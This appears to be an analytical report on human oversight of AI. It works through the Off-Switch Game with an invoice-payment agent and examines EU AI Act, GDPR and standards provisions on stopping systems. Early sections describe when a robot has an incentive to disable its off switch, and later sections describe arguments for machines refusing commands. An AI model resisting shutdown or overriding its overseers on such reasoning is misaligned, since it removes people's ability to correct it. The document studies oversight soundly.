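Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a mathematical model with one person and one robot. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It moves first and has three options:

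- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose that the robot is the invoice agent, with a payment ready to send. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the invoice being genuine, in which case paying is worth +10 to the wholesaler, and 0.4 to it being a fraud, in which case paying is worth −10. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a clerk who always judges correctly, she lets a good payment through and blocks a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

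Suppose the clerk makes mistakes at rate *e*, whether the invoice is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than paying at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the wholesaler would do better to let the agent pay without asking.

The threshold depends on how sure the agent is. If it believes with probability *p* that a payment is good, and the clerk errs with probability *e*, paying at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the clerk is wrong less often than the agent would be by paying at once. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should ask only a clerk who errs less than 5 per cent of the time.

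Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Here U is the value of the action, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the chance that the person lets an action of that value go ahead. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. In the invoice example, Δ is 4 − 10*e*. They prove that if the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants has no reason to wait unless the person is infallible.

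When the robot's belief follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The term π′(U) measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is unsure of the action's value and the person is good at telling good actions from bad ones. It is less attractive when the robot has a strong expectation about the value and she overrules it often. The paper's example of someone who is bad at telling them apart is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch.

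Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less good for the people it serves. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The model makes several assumptions that matter in practice:

- The robot's goal is the person's good. A robot that takes its goal for granted has a reason to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational.
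- Asking is free. If each check costs the wholesaler 1, waiting is worth 5 − 10*e*, and the clerk's error rate must be below 0.3.
- The robot makes a single decision, and the person is its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that with another source, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.
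- The person's mistakes follow a simple pattern. The invoice example uses a fixed error rate. The paper assumes instead that people err mostly when little is at stake.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes what it calls typically unrealistic restrictions on the robot's beliefs and on the pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics. The assumption about the robot's goal matters more, because a robot that pursues a different goal would have no reason to wait for the human's decision, however rarely the human makes mistakes. For such a robot, the argument from error correction supports a switch that the robot cannot reach.

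### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes gain control over their lives by giving up the power to change their minds. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said while he could hear the Sirens. A gambler may ask a betting site to lock her out for a year. The wholesaler's finance director, who knows that fraudsters impersonate executives, may set the invoice agent to refuse any payment to a new account for 48 hours, even if she orders it herself. A law guaranteeing every user the power to cancel such a rule instantly would take away the protection these people had chosen.

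Defenders of the principle can accept most of this, because choosing "how" to delegate can include choosing terms that are hard to reverse. But people who bind themselves cannot foresee everything. If a vital supplier will go out of business unless it is paid today, the 48-hour rule may do more damage than the fraud it guards against. A second signature could release the payment early and still stop a fraudster who has fooled only one person, and an end date keeps the gambler's lockout from lasting for life. The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring an instant, unconditional stop for every system, but a weak one against keeping some way to undo the delegation.

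It doesn't justify binding other people either. The director may have good reasons to remove the clerk's "hold" button, but the clerk has not exercised any autonomy by losing the button.

### When the system is the better judge

Human intervention can make matters worse, as it did at Three Mile Island. Elish quotes the journalist Mike Gray, who said the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not shut off the pumps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a more routine case, in which pilots defer by default to collision-avoidance systems when they have only a split second to react. AI4People allows for such cases by counting efficacy among the reasons for delegating. In the off-switch game, these are the cases where *e* is greater than 1 − *p*.

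One reply is that the comparison is often unfair to people. The operators at Three Mile Island had false information, so the accident is partly an argument for better instruments. A person can also improve a system's results without being more accurate overall. Suppose the invoice agent is wrong about 5 invoices in 100, while the clerk, working alone, would be wrong about 20. If she took over every decision, mistakes would quadruple. But if she overrides the agent only four times, when she has information it lacks, and is right three of those times, the number of mistakes falls from 5 to 3. Experiments are needed to establish whether people are this selective.

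Some writers would instead let the machine refuse. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) identifies three kinds of justification for disobeying a command: evidence that refusal is necessary, a legal or ethical norm that requires it, and practical efficiency. On this view, the operator should in some cases have no choice about whether the machine refuses. At Three Mile Island, refusal on the first ground would have helped if the automatic system had kept the pumps running, but it would have made things worse if the machine had been relying on the false reading.

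The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that building moral reasoning into AI systems may well lead to more unintended consequences and less human control. His worry applies most clearly to refusals on ethical grounds, since a machine with poor ethical judgment could refuse the command that would correct it. A short, published list of commands that a machine will refuse seems safer than a general licence to refuse on ethical grounds, because people can examine the list before they delegate.

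### When stopping does harm

A surgical robot that halts halfway through an incision, or a car that halts in the fast lane, may hurt someone who would have been unharmed if it had carried on. The off-switch game can represent this, because the value of 0 it gives to switching off is only a baseline for comparison. Suppose that stopping the invoice agent has a value of −5, because the warehouse runs out of stock while staff sort out the accounts. Waiting for a clerk who judges correctly is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, which is less than before but still better than paying at once. If stopping is as bad as the mistake it prevents, with a value of −10, waiting is worth 2, the same as paying at once, and the power to stop adds nothing.

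The usual reply is that engineers can reduce the harm from stopping by designing a safe state for the system to stop in. This works well for the invoice agent, which can finish a half-sent batch before it pauses. It works less well for an aircraft, which has no safe state until it lands. In flight, the useful power is to hand control to a pilot who is ready for it, and "termination" in the EGE's sense has to wait until landing.

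### Losing the choice together

Competition may prevent wholesalers from going back to clerks even if each is free to do so. Suppose that agents pay suppliers within a minute and clerks take two days. Suppliers then offer discounts to the fast payers, and a firm that keeps its clerks loses business. After ten years the skills have gone, as the German Ethics Council feared, and suppliers have stopped sending invoices that a person can read. A firm that went back to clerks would now go out of business. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note a similar pressure on armies, where the advantage of speed may influence how much human judgment commanders regard as acceptable.

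Dependence isn't always a loss of self-determination, since most people depend on electricity and would not feel freer without it. But electricity users also have regulators, repair crews and several suppliers, and the grid doesn't make decisions such as who gets a loan. A better reply is that the problem is collective and has to be solved collectively. An industry could agree to regularly practise making payments manually, or a legislature could require banks to accept orders from people as well as from agents. These measures cost money, and a single firm has little reason to pay for them alone. The objection therefore shows that giving each user a revocable choice is not enough.

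### When the choice harms somebody else

The principle may also protect those who delegate a decision but not the other people it affects. Suppose the wholesaler's agent delays payments to self-employed hauliers because they rarely complain. The company chose this, its clerk can stop it at any time, and neither objects. The off-switch game counts only the value to the person the system serves, so a delay worth +10 to the wholesaler and −30 to a haulier counts as +10. Making the agent wait for the clerk's decision won't help the haulier, because a clerk who correctly judges her employer's interests will let the delay go ahead.

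The argument from self-determination does not license this, because it covers people's own affairs and the haulier's income is not only the wholesaler's affair. The haulier can use the same argument, since she too has an interest in not living by standards that others have set. But it doesn't follow that she should be able to switch off the agent, which also pays a hundred other people. A right to have somebody reconsider her own case would suit her better. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* sets out legal and ethical grounds for refusal, which could also protect her by letting the agent decline an order to break a payment deadline. She can rely on this provided that somebody other than the wholesaler decides which orders the agent may refuse.

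### Whether some decisions should never be delegated

Scott Robbins, in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), argues that people interested in meaningful human control should first have asked which outputs are appropriate for a machine. He argues that machines should describe but not evaluate. On this view, a machine may report that an invoice is 40 euros higher than the order, but should not call a haulier unreliable. The abstract of his 2022 talk, *What Machine’s Shouldn’t Do*, includes systems that evaluate loan applications or criminals for sentencing among its examples of systems with a large impact. In it, he concludes that people should restrict machines to descriptive outputs, because evaluative terms also express how the world ought to be.

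He gives four reasons. Nobody can measure how effective an evaluating machine is. Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. They should not be in a position to change people's values. And people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide.

The difficulty of measuring effectiveness is the most important of these for the power to stop. If there is no way to tell whether the agent has ranked a haulier wrongly, the clerk's error rate has no meaning either, and nobody can tell whether her overrides help, even if she has a stop button.

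*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) distinguishes between evaluating something against a criterion, deciding which grounds matter, and authorising action on those grounds. This distinction can be used to reply to Robbins. A system can competently determine that a proposal meets a stated rubric, but this does not show that the rubric captures what the organisation ought to care about. The wholesaler could define a reliable haulier as one who arrives on the promised day at least 95 times in 100, and leave the agent to apply the definition. People would have chosen the criterion, and anyone could check the agent's results against the delivery records.

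Robbins might answer that the agent is then only describing. If so, he and his critics disagree less than it seems, mainly about cases where nobody can write the criterion down, such as whether a late delivery was excusable. The reply also doesn't resolve his worry about values, because a company that can count late deliveries automatically may gradually stop caring about the haulier who always helps to unload.

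His reason about moral agency depends on an unresolved dispute. A functionalist would ask why anyone should deny agency to a system that behaves like an agent. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) replies that a recording played in court may produce the same words as a witness, but only the witness is governed by the norms of testimony. A functionalist need not accept this comparison, because an AI model can answer a new question and a recording cannot. The reason about justifying considerations is limited to "contemporary" AI and may not hold for later systems. Current models readily give reasons when asked, but it is harder to tell whether those reasons determined the output.

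Liu and Xu instead set limits according to risk. They would let AI handle routine tasks alone, require supervision for moderate-risk tasks such as content moderation, and allow AI only a supporting role in surgery or the use of weapons. Robbins's rule would exclude a program that rates films, which harms hardly anyone, but could allow one that reports whether a scan contains a tumour, where a mistake may kill. Risk seems the better test of how much human control a decision needs, but Robbins's distinction is more useful for finding decisions where control would be ineffective because nobody could recognise a mistake.

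Any absolute limit, like the European Parliament's rule for surgeons, also takes away part of the choice that the EGE wanted to protect. A ban on sentencing by algorithm would overrule a defendant who distrusts judges and would prefer an algorithm. The ban can still be right, for example because victims and other defendants have an interest in how courts work, but its supporters need to argue from those interests, not from the defendant's autonomy alone.

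### What reasoning can settle, and what needs data

Reasoning can settle whether a conclusion follows and what evidence is relevant. Suppose the invoice agent is right 99 times in 100 and the clerk approves everything. Her error rate is only 1 per cent, but her approval adds nothing, because the wholesaler would get the same result without her. To learn whether oversight works, researchers must therefore look separately at the cases where the system is wrong.

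The numbers have to come from observation. They include how often people catch a system's mistakes, how often they reverse a correct decision, how long a check takes, and how much is lost when the system is stopped. The agent's confidence also has to be checked against how often it is right. If it is 95 per cent sure of its payments but right about only 60 per cent of them, it will go ahead without asking a clerk who errs 10 per cent of the time. By the arithmetic above, the wholesaler then gets an average of 2 from each payment instead of the 5 it would get if the agent asked.

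The argument from responsibility also depends on facts, such as whether the person in charge understands the system and whether investigators blame her for things she could not have known. The objection about collective loss depends on whether firms keep people who can do the work by hand. Only the claim that people are entitled to run their own lives does not depend on such facts.

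## What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes part of the principle a legal duty, but mainly for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint people to oversee them. The Act contains no general right to choose whether, when and how to delegate.

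The wholesaler's invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying suppliers. A better example for this law is a program that ranks self-employed hauliers by reliability and gives more deliveries to those ranked higher. Suppose the wholesaler buys such a program and asks a dispatcher to oversee it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph, providers must design high-risk systems so that natural persons (human beings) can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Having a second AI system check the first would therefore not be enough.

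The second paragraph states the purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This purpose is narrower than the EGE's reasoning, which started from people's freedom to live by their own standards, and it doesn't cover a dispatcher who simply prefers to allocate the deliveries herself.

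The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider of the ranking program might build in a "hold" button and instruct the wholesaler to review any haulier who falls more than ten places. The provider therefore settles much of how the wholesaler will delegate decisions before the wholesaler buys the program.

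The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Closest part of the principle | What it could mean for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Transparency and predictability | She knows that rankings are unreliable for hauliers with few deliveries, and can see when a score suddenly drops |
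| Remain aware of automation bias | None | She knows that she may accept a ranking just because the program produced it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Transparency | She knows that a score of 80 predicts punctuality and does not measure care with the goods |
| Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Choosing whether and when to delegate | She allocates the work herself during a snowstorm, or restores deliveries to a haulier whom the program wrongly demoted |
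| Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Intervention and termination | She stops the program, and deliveries that it has already allocated still have a driver |

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may argue that a particular system does not need a stop button. The first three give more detail than the EGE did about what users need to know, but they also provide no way to measure it. The EU's legislators named "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, in the recitals to their 2026 amendment of the Act, but Article 14 sets no limit on how often a system may surprise its overseer.

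The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a dispatcher can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

The fourth capability comes closest to the choice that the EGE described, and in one respect it is broader. The EGE wrote of stopping a system when users consider this morally required, whereas Article 14 does not restrict the overseer's reasons. But the capability applies to particular situations, so it gives the dispatcher no say in whether the wholesaler uses the program at all. It is also a requirement on the program's design, so a program that lets her override its rankings complies with Article 14 even if her manager orders her to accept every one.

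The fifth capability includes a safe state, which the EGE's wording lacked. The capability has no time limit, so whether a stop is fast enough depends on the provider's assessment of the risk.

The last paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. If a stadium camera matches a man to a list of banned visitors, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the second check will catch none of the first reviewer's 20 mistakes.

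The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This large exception weakens the rule where it would be especially valuable, because a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

### What the deployer must do

Article 14 binds the provider, so by itself it would allow the wholesaler to buy a well-designed program and leave nobody watching it. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a dispatcher who needs a manager's signature for each override has little power, even with an override button. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum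 time for checking a ranking or maximum number of rankings per overseer.

Under Article 26, if the wholesaler has reason to think that using the program as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the program and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives, but this requirement does not give the workers a veto.

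For the invoice agent, the Act offers the clerk much less. Article 4, which covers all AI systems, originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that they need only take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level.

### Which systems count as high-risk

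An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, generally where the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing whether someone can have a loan.

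In May 2026, the European Commission set out its interpretation of these categories in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft was open for comment until 23 June, and no final version appears to have been published by mid-November. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the draft is not binding but is the best available indication of how authorities will apply the rules.

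According to the Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the Commission writes in the draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The provider of the ranking program therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by requiring the dispatcher to approve each list. This seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty to make oversight effective by adding even poor oversight.

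Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a person's assessment. The law firm Freshfields explains that the nature and degree of human involvement may help a provider show that a system has only such a limited role. A tool that puts delivery times in a table for the dispatcher might qualify. The ranking program would not, because it profiles people by scoring their reliability, and the exemption excludes profiling.

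The Data Protection Report also describes examples very close to the hauliers' situation. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it allocates delivery slots using reliability metrics, but not if it allocates tasks by neutral factors such as location or availability. The wholesaler could therefore use a program that sends each job to the nearest free lorry and have no duty under Article 14, even if a haulier who lives far from the warehouse loses most of her income.

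### AI agents and the models behind them

Under the Act, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, and there is no separate high-risk category for agents. According to Mondaq's summary, the Commission's draft treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system. The same applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If one agent collected the delivery records, a second scored the hauliers and a third sent out the jobs, the provider could not present the first as harmless data collection. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as ruling out the Article 6(3) exemptions for such combinations.

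Two other points in the draft would bring more agents under the Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte reports that a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses in its instructions and marketing. According to the Data Protection Report, a company that sets up a general-purpose agent for a high-risk task can itself become the provider. A wholesaler that told its office assistant software to rank the hauliers could therefore become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and the design duties of Article 14.

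Many agents would still fall outside the list, which usually doesn't cover booking travel, writing software or paying invoices. Yet the harm an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. An invoice agent with unlimited access to a bank account could ruin the wholesaler in an afternoon, but Article 14 would not require the agent's provider to include a stop button, so the wholesaler would have to obtain one by contract. The EGE's principle covers such agents because it applies to all autonomous technologies.

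Separate rules bind providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run. Since August 2025 these providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. None of these duties lets an agent's user intervene in what it does.

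Model providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must assess systemic risks, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8 of the code, which requires providers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible enough resources. The commitment covers how a developer controls its own risks and gives no role to people who use the model, such as a clerk whose invoice agent runs on it.

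### When the duties begin

Article 14 and Article 26 do not apply yet. Because standards and national authorities were not ready, the amending regulation moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendment mainly moved deadlines and simplified procedures, and left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

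The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the provider sells its first copy of the ranking program in November 2027, it can keep selling unchanged copies for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private company's unchanged system has no deadline, which gives its provider a reason not to add a better stop function when one becomes available.

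Providers will also need to know what counts as effective oversight. The amended Act provides for the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties, and European standards bodies are preparing technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply.

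The standard for oversight, prEN 18229-3, is not yet final. DIN, the German standards institute, issued its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and still lists it as a draft. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

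The draft's headings show where its drafters thought Article 14 needed more detail. Some clauses cover how long a person has to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. The measures fall into three categories: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. A weekly review might be enough for the ranking program if the wholesaler can give a haulier her work back, but it would not stop a robot arm from hitting someone.

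DIN also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, separate from the one on awareness. Providers would have to examine what overseers do as well as tell them about the problem, which would address the weakest part of Article 14. There are separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. The clauses on biometric identification cover keeping reviewers independent and technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches. All of this may change before publication, and providers can comply with the Act in other ways.

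### Rights of the person about whom a system decides

The haulier cannot use any of the five capabilities in Article 14, because they belong to the people the deployer appoints. Under Article 26, the wholesaler must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about her. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms her. She has to turn to data protection law for a chance to have somebody reconsider the decision.

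Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing most of one's deliveries would probably qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

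The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company can have an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities narrowed it in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, under which a reviewer counts only if her oversight is meaningful and she has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its method and argued that the lender made the decision. On SCHUFA's reading, it would have had no duty to explain the score to her, and the lender could not have explained it.

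If an outside company sold reliability scores and the wholesaler nearly always followed them, the haulier could use the same argument against that company. The Court did not specify how strongly a user must rely on a score, so the outcome would be hard to predict if the dispatcher departed from one ranking in five.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled on what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles by which Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data about her would have changed the outcome might be. A haulier, for example, could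 be told that two fewer late deliveries would have kept it in the top group. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

These rights let the haulier have her own case reconsidered, but mostly after the decision, when the work may have gone to someone else. If the dispatcher seriously considers each ranking, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the haulier loses her Article 22 rights even if the dispatcher's judgment is poor.

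In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for the wholesaler to justify automating its allocations, because the availability of a dispatcher would no longer be enough to defeat its case. The proposal is separate from the one that became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which does not amend the GDPR.

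### Machinery rules and the Council of Europe's convention

EU law on machinery has had a detailed stop rule for much longer. The Machinery Directive of 2006, and the Machinery Regulation that replaces it from 20 January 2027, require manufacturers to fit most machines with an emergency stop. The operator must be able to see and reach it quickly. It must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating further risks, and work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Manufacturers may omit the device where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

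These rules answer questions that Article 14 leaves open. If the wholesaler's clerk released the "hold" button on the invoice agent and forty suspicious payments immediately went out, that would be the software equivalent of a restart that the machinery rules forbid. The rules also treat an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Such rules are harder to write for an agent than for a saw, because it is less clear what counts as an agent having stopped.

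Under the amending regulation, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it, and takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. Each party must respect human dignity and individual autonomy, provide adequate oversight suited to the context, and give people remedies and procedural safeguards when AI significantly affects their human rights. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must address the risks but can choose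 how.

The convention is therefore much less detailed than Article 14 about what an overseer can do, but more detailed about the people affected. It also requires states to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. In 2017, Catelijne Muller described the choice of whether to use AI as one for society, and this assessment is a version of that choice.

### Whether the legal duty can achieve its purpose

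Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, doubts that Article 14 can do as much as people expect. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her chapter on the article and a podcast about it. She groups the requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She objects that a civil servant may be formally accountable for a decision without the understanding or time to influence it, and so be set up for failure. This is the position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", now with a basis in statute.

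Fink also distinguishes between people put in the loop to improve the output, to make the process fair, and to be accountable. She thinks people are poor at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output but good at listening to those affected. If she is right, the dispatcher would be more useful answering the haulier's phone call than checking 300 rankings, but Article 14 directs the dispatcher's attention largely towards the rankings. Fink also worries that companies will treat the overseer as a reason to relax their other safeguards.

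The best reply is that Article 14(2) presents oversight as a defence against the risks that remain after other measures. The Act separately requires risk management, suitable data, accuracy and robustness, so a provider that relied on the dispatcher alone would break several other articles. An overseer may also have information that the system lacks. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a preprint, defends human oversight as a necessary safeguard but finds problematic assumptions about human judgment, access to knowledge and institutional responsibility in the Act's version of it.

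This reply is a good reason to keep Article 14, but it does not address Fink's point about what people can do well. An overseer who misses most errors is also a poor defence against the remaining risks. The more promising answer is to give the overseer a narrowly defined task and the means to perform it, as Fink recommends and the draft standard's clauses on reaction time and overload might encourage.

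Authorities will then have to find out whether a company has done this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many settings. With a checklist, an inspector can confirm that the dispatcher has been trained and that her stop button works. To learn whether she catches mistakes, the inspector would have to insert some wrong rankings and count how many she corrects, and how many correct rankings she changes.

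Early signs suggest that companies are treating human oversight as paperwork. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. This is a practitioner's observation, not a survey finding, so it doesn't show how common the habit is. Enforcement records can't settle the question yet, because providers don't have to comply with Article 14 until December 2027 at the earliest. From then on, authorities can fine a provider or deployer up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a breach, but only if they can show that the oversight was inadequate.

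## What predictability and monitorability require in practice

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to stop in a safe state but sets no limit on how long stopping may take. Engineers can work out a limit from the harm that the stop should prevent.

### The time budget of a stop

Before a system can be stopped, a sign of trouble has to appear, and someone has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and give the command. The system then has to reach a safe state. All of this must take less time than the system needs to do irreversible harm.

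Suppose the wholesaler's agent starts paying 10 forged invoices a minute. An alert reaches the clerk after 4 minutes. She needs 6 minutes to understand the problem and decide what to do, and 1 minute to revoke the agent's access. In those 11 minutes, the agent has made 110 payments. If each is just under the 500-euro limit, the company has lost almost 55,000 euros, even though the alert, the clerk and the stop function all worked as planned.

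Now suppose the bank holds every payment for 15 minutes before releasing it. When the clerk stops the agent, the first forged payment is still 4 minutes from release, so none of the 110 is final. If the agent makes *r* payments a minute, the stop takes *T* minutes and the hold lasts *H* minutes, the number of payments lost is

N = r × max(T − H, 0).

The wholesaler could also change other parts of the process:

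| Change | Time until the agent stops | Payments lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 minutes | 110 |
| The alert comes after 2 minutes instead of 4 | 9 minutes | 90 |
| The clerk pauses the agent first and investigates afterwards | 5 minutes | 50 |
| The agent makes only 1 payment a minute | 11 minutes | 11 |
| The bank holds each payment for 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 0 |

Pausing before investigating more than halves the loss, and it does little harm if the clerk can easily end the pause. Slowing the agent down seems even better, but only if the alert comes just as early. If the alert requires 40 suspicious payments, the slower agent takes 40 minutes to trigger it, and 47 payments go out.

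The hold works best, but only if the clerk's command cancels the waiting payments as well as preventing new ones, and the sign of trouble appears before the money moves. If the first sign is an odd entry on the bank statement, the hold delays that sign by as long as it delays the payments, and the company still loses 110 payments.

People therefore don't need to react quickly when an action can be undone, as when a clerk has 15 minutes to reverse a payment. When an irreversible, critical task fails, *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for immediate termination or escalation to a person. Some of the harm may already have happened by then, so a check before the irreversible step is more useful than a fast response after it.

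Many physical systems have to respond to hazards faster than a person can. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines with AI, therefore assigns rapid hazards such as collisions to automatic protection. It reserves for people the decisions that involve ambiguity, authorisation or ethical judgment and allow enough time to think. The time available before harm occurs thus helps determine who or what should be able to stop a system, as well as how quickly it must stop. For example, a human supervisor can't use a stop button in time to prevent harm that follows within half a second, however prominent the button is.

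### Different kinds of predictability

The EGE asked for predictability without defining it. The word covers at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

A system is repeatable if it always gives the same output for the same input. Many AI models aren't, because they choose each word partly at random, so the invoice agent might approve an invoice on Monday and query an identical one on Tuesday. Repeatability makes faults easier to reproduce and fix, but a repeatable system can still make the same mistake every time, such as reading 4,50 euros as 450.

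A system with a known error rate can be predictable on average without being predictable in each case. If the agent gets 1 invoice in 100 wrong and the errors are independent, the wholesaler can expect about 10 errors in 1,000 invoices, and between 4 and 16 in most such batches. That is enough to budget for corrections, but the clerk still does not know which invoices are wrong.

Errors are often correlated. If a large supplier redesigns its invoices, the agent may misread all 80 in the same week after months with hardly any mistakes. An average error rate also counts small and large errors equally. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that high average success can conceal rare but severe failures, and recommends that testers report the worst outcomes they observed and the severity of each violation.

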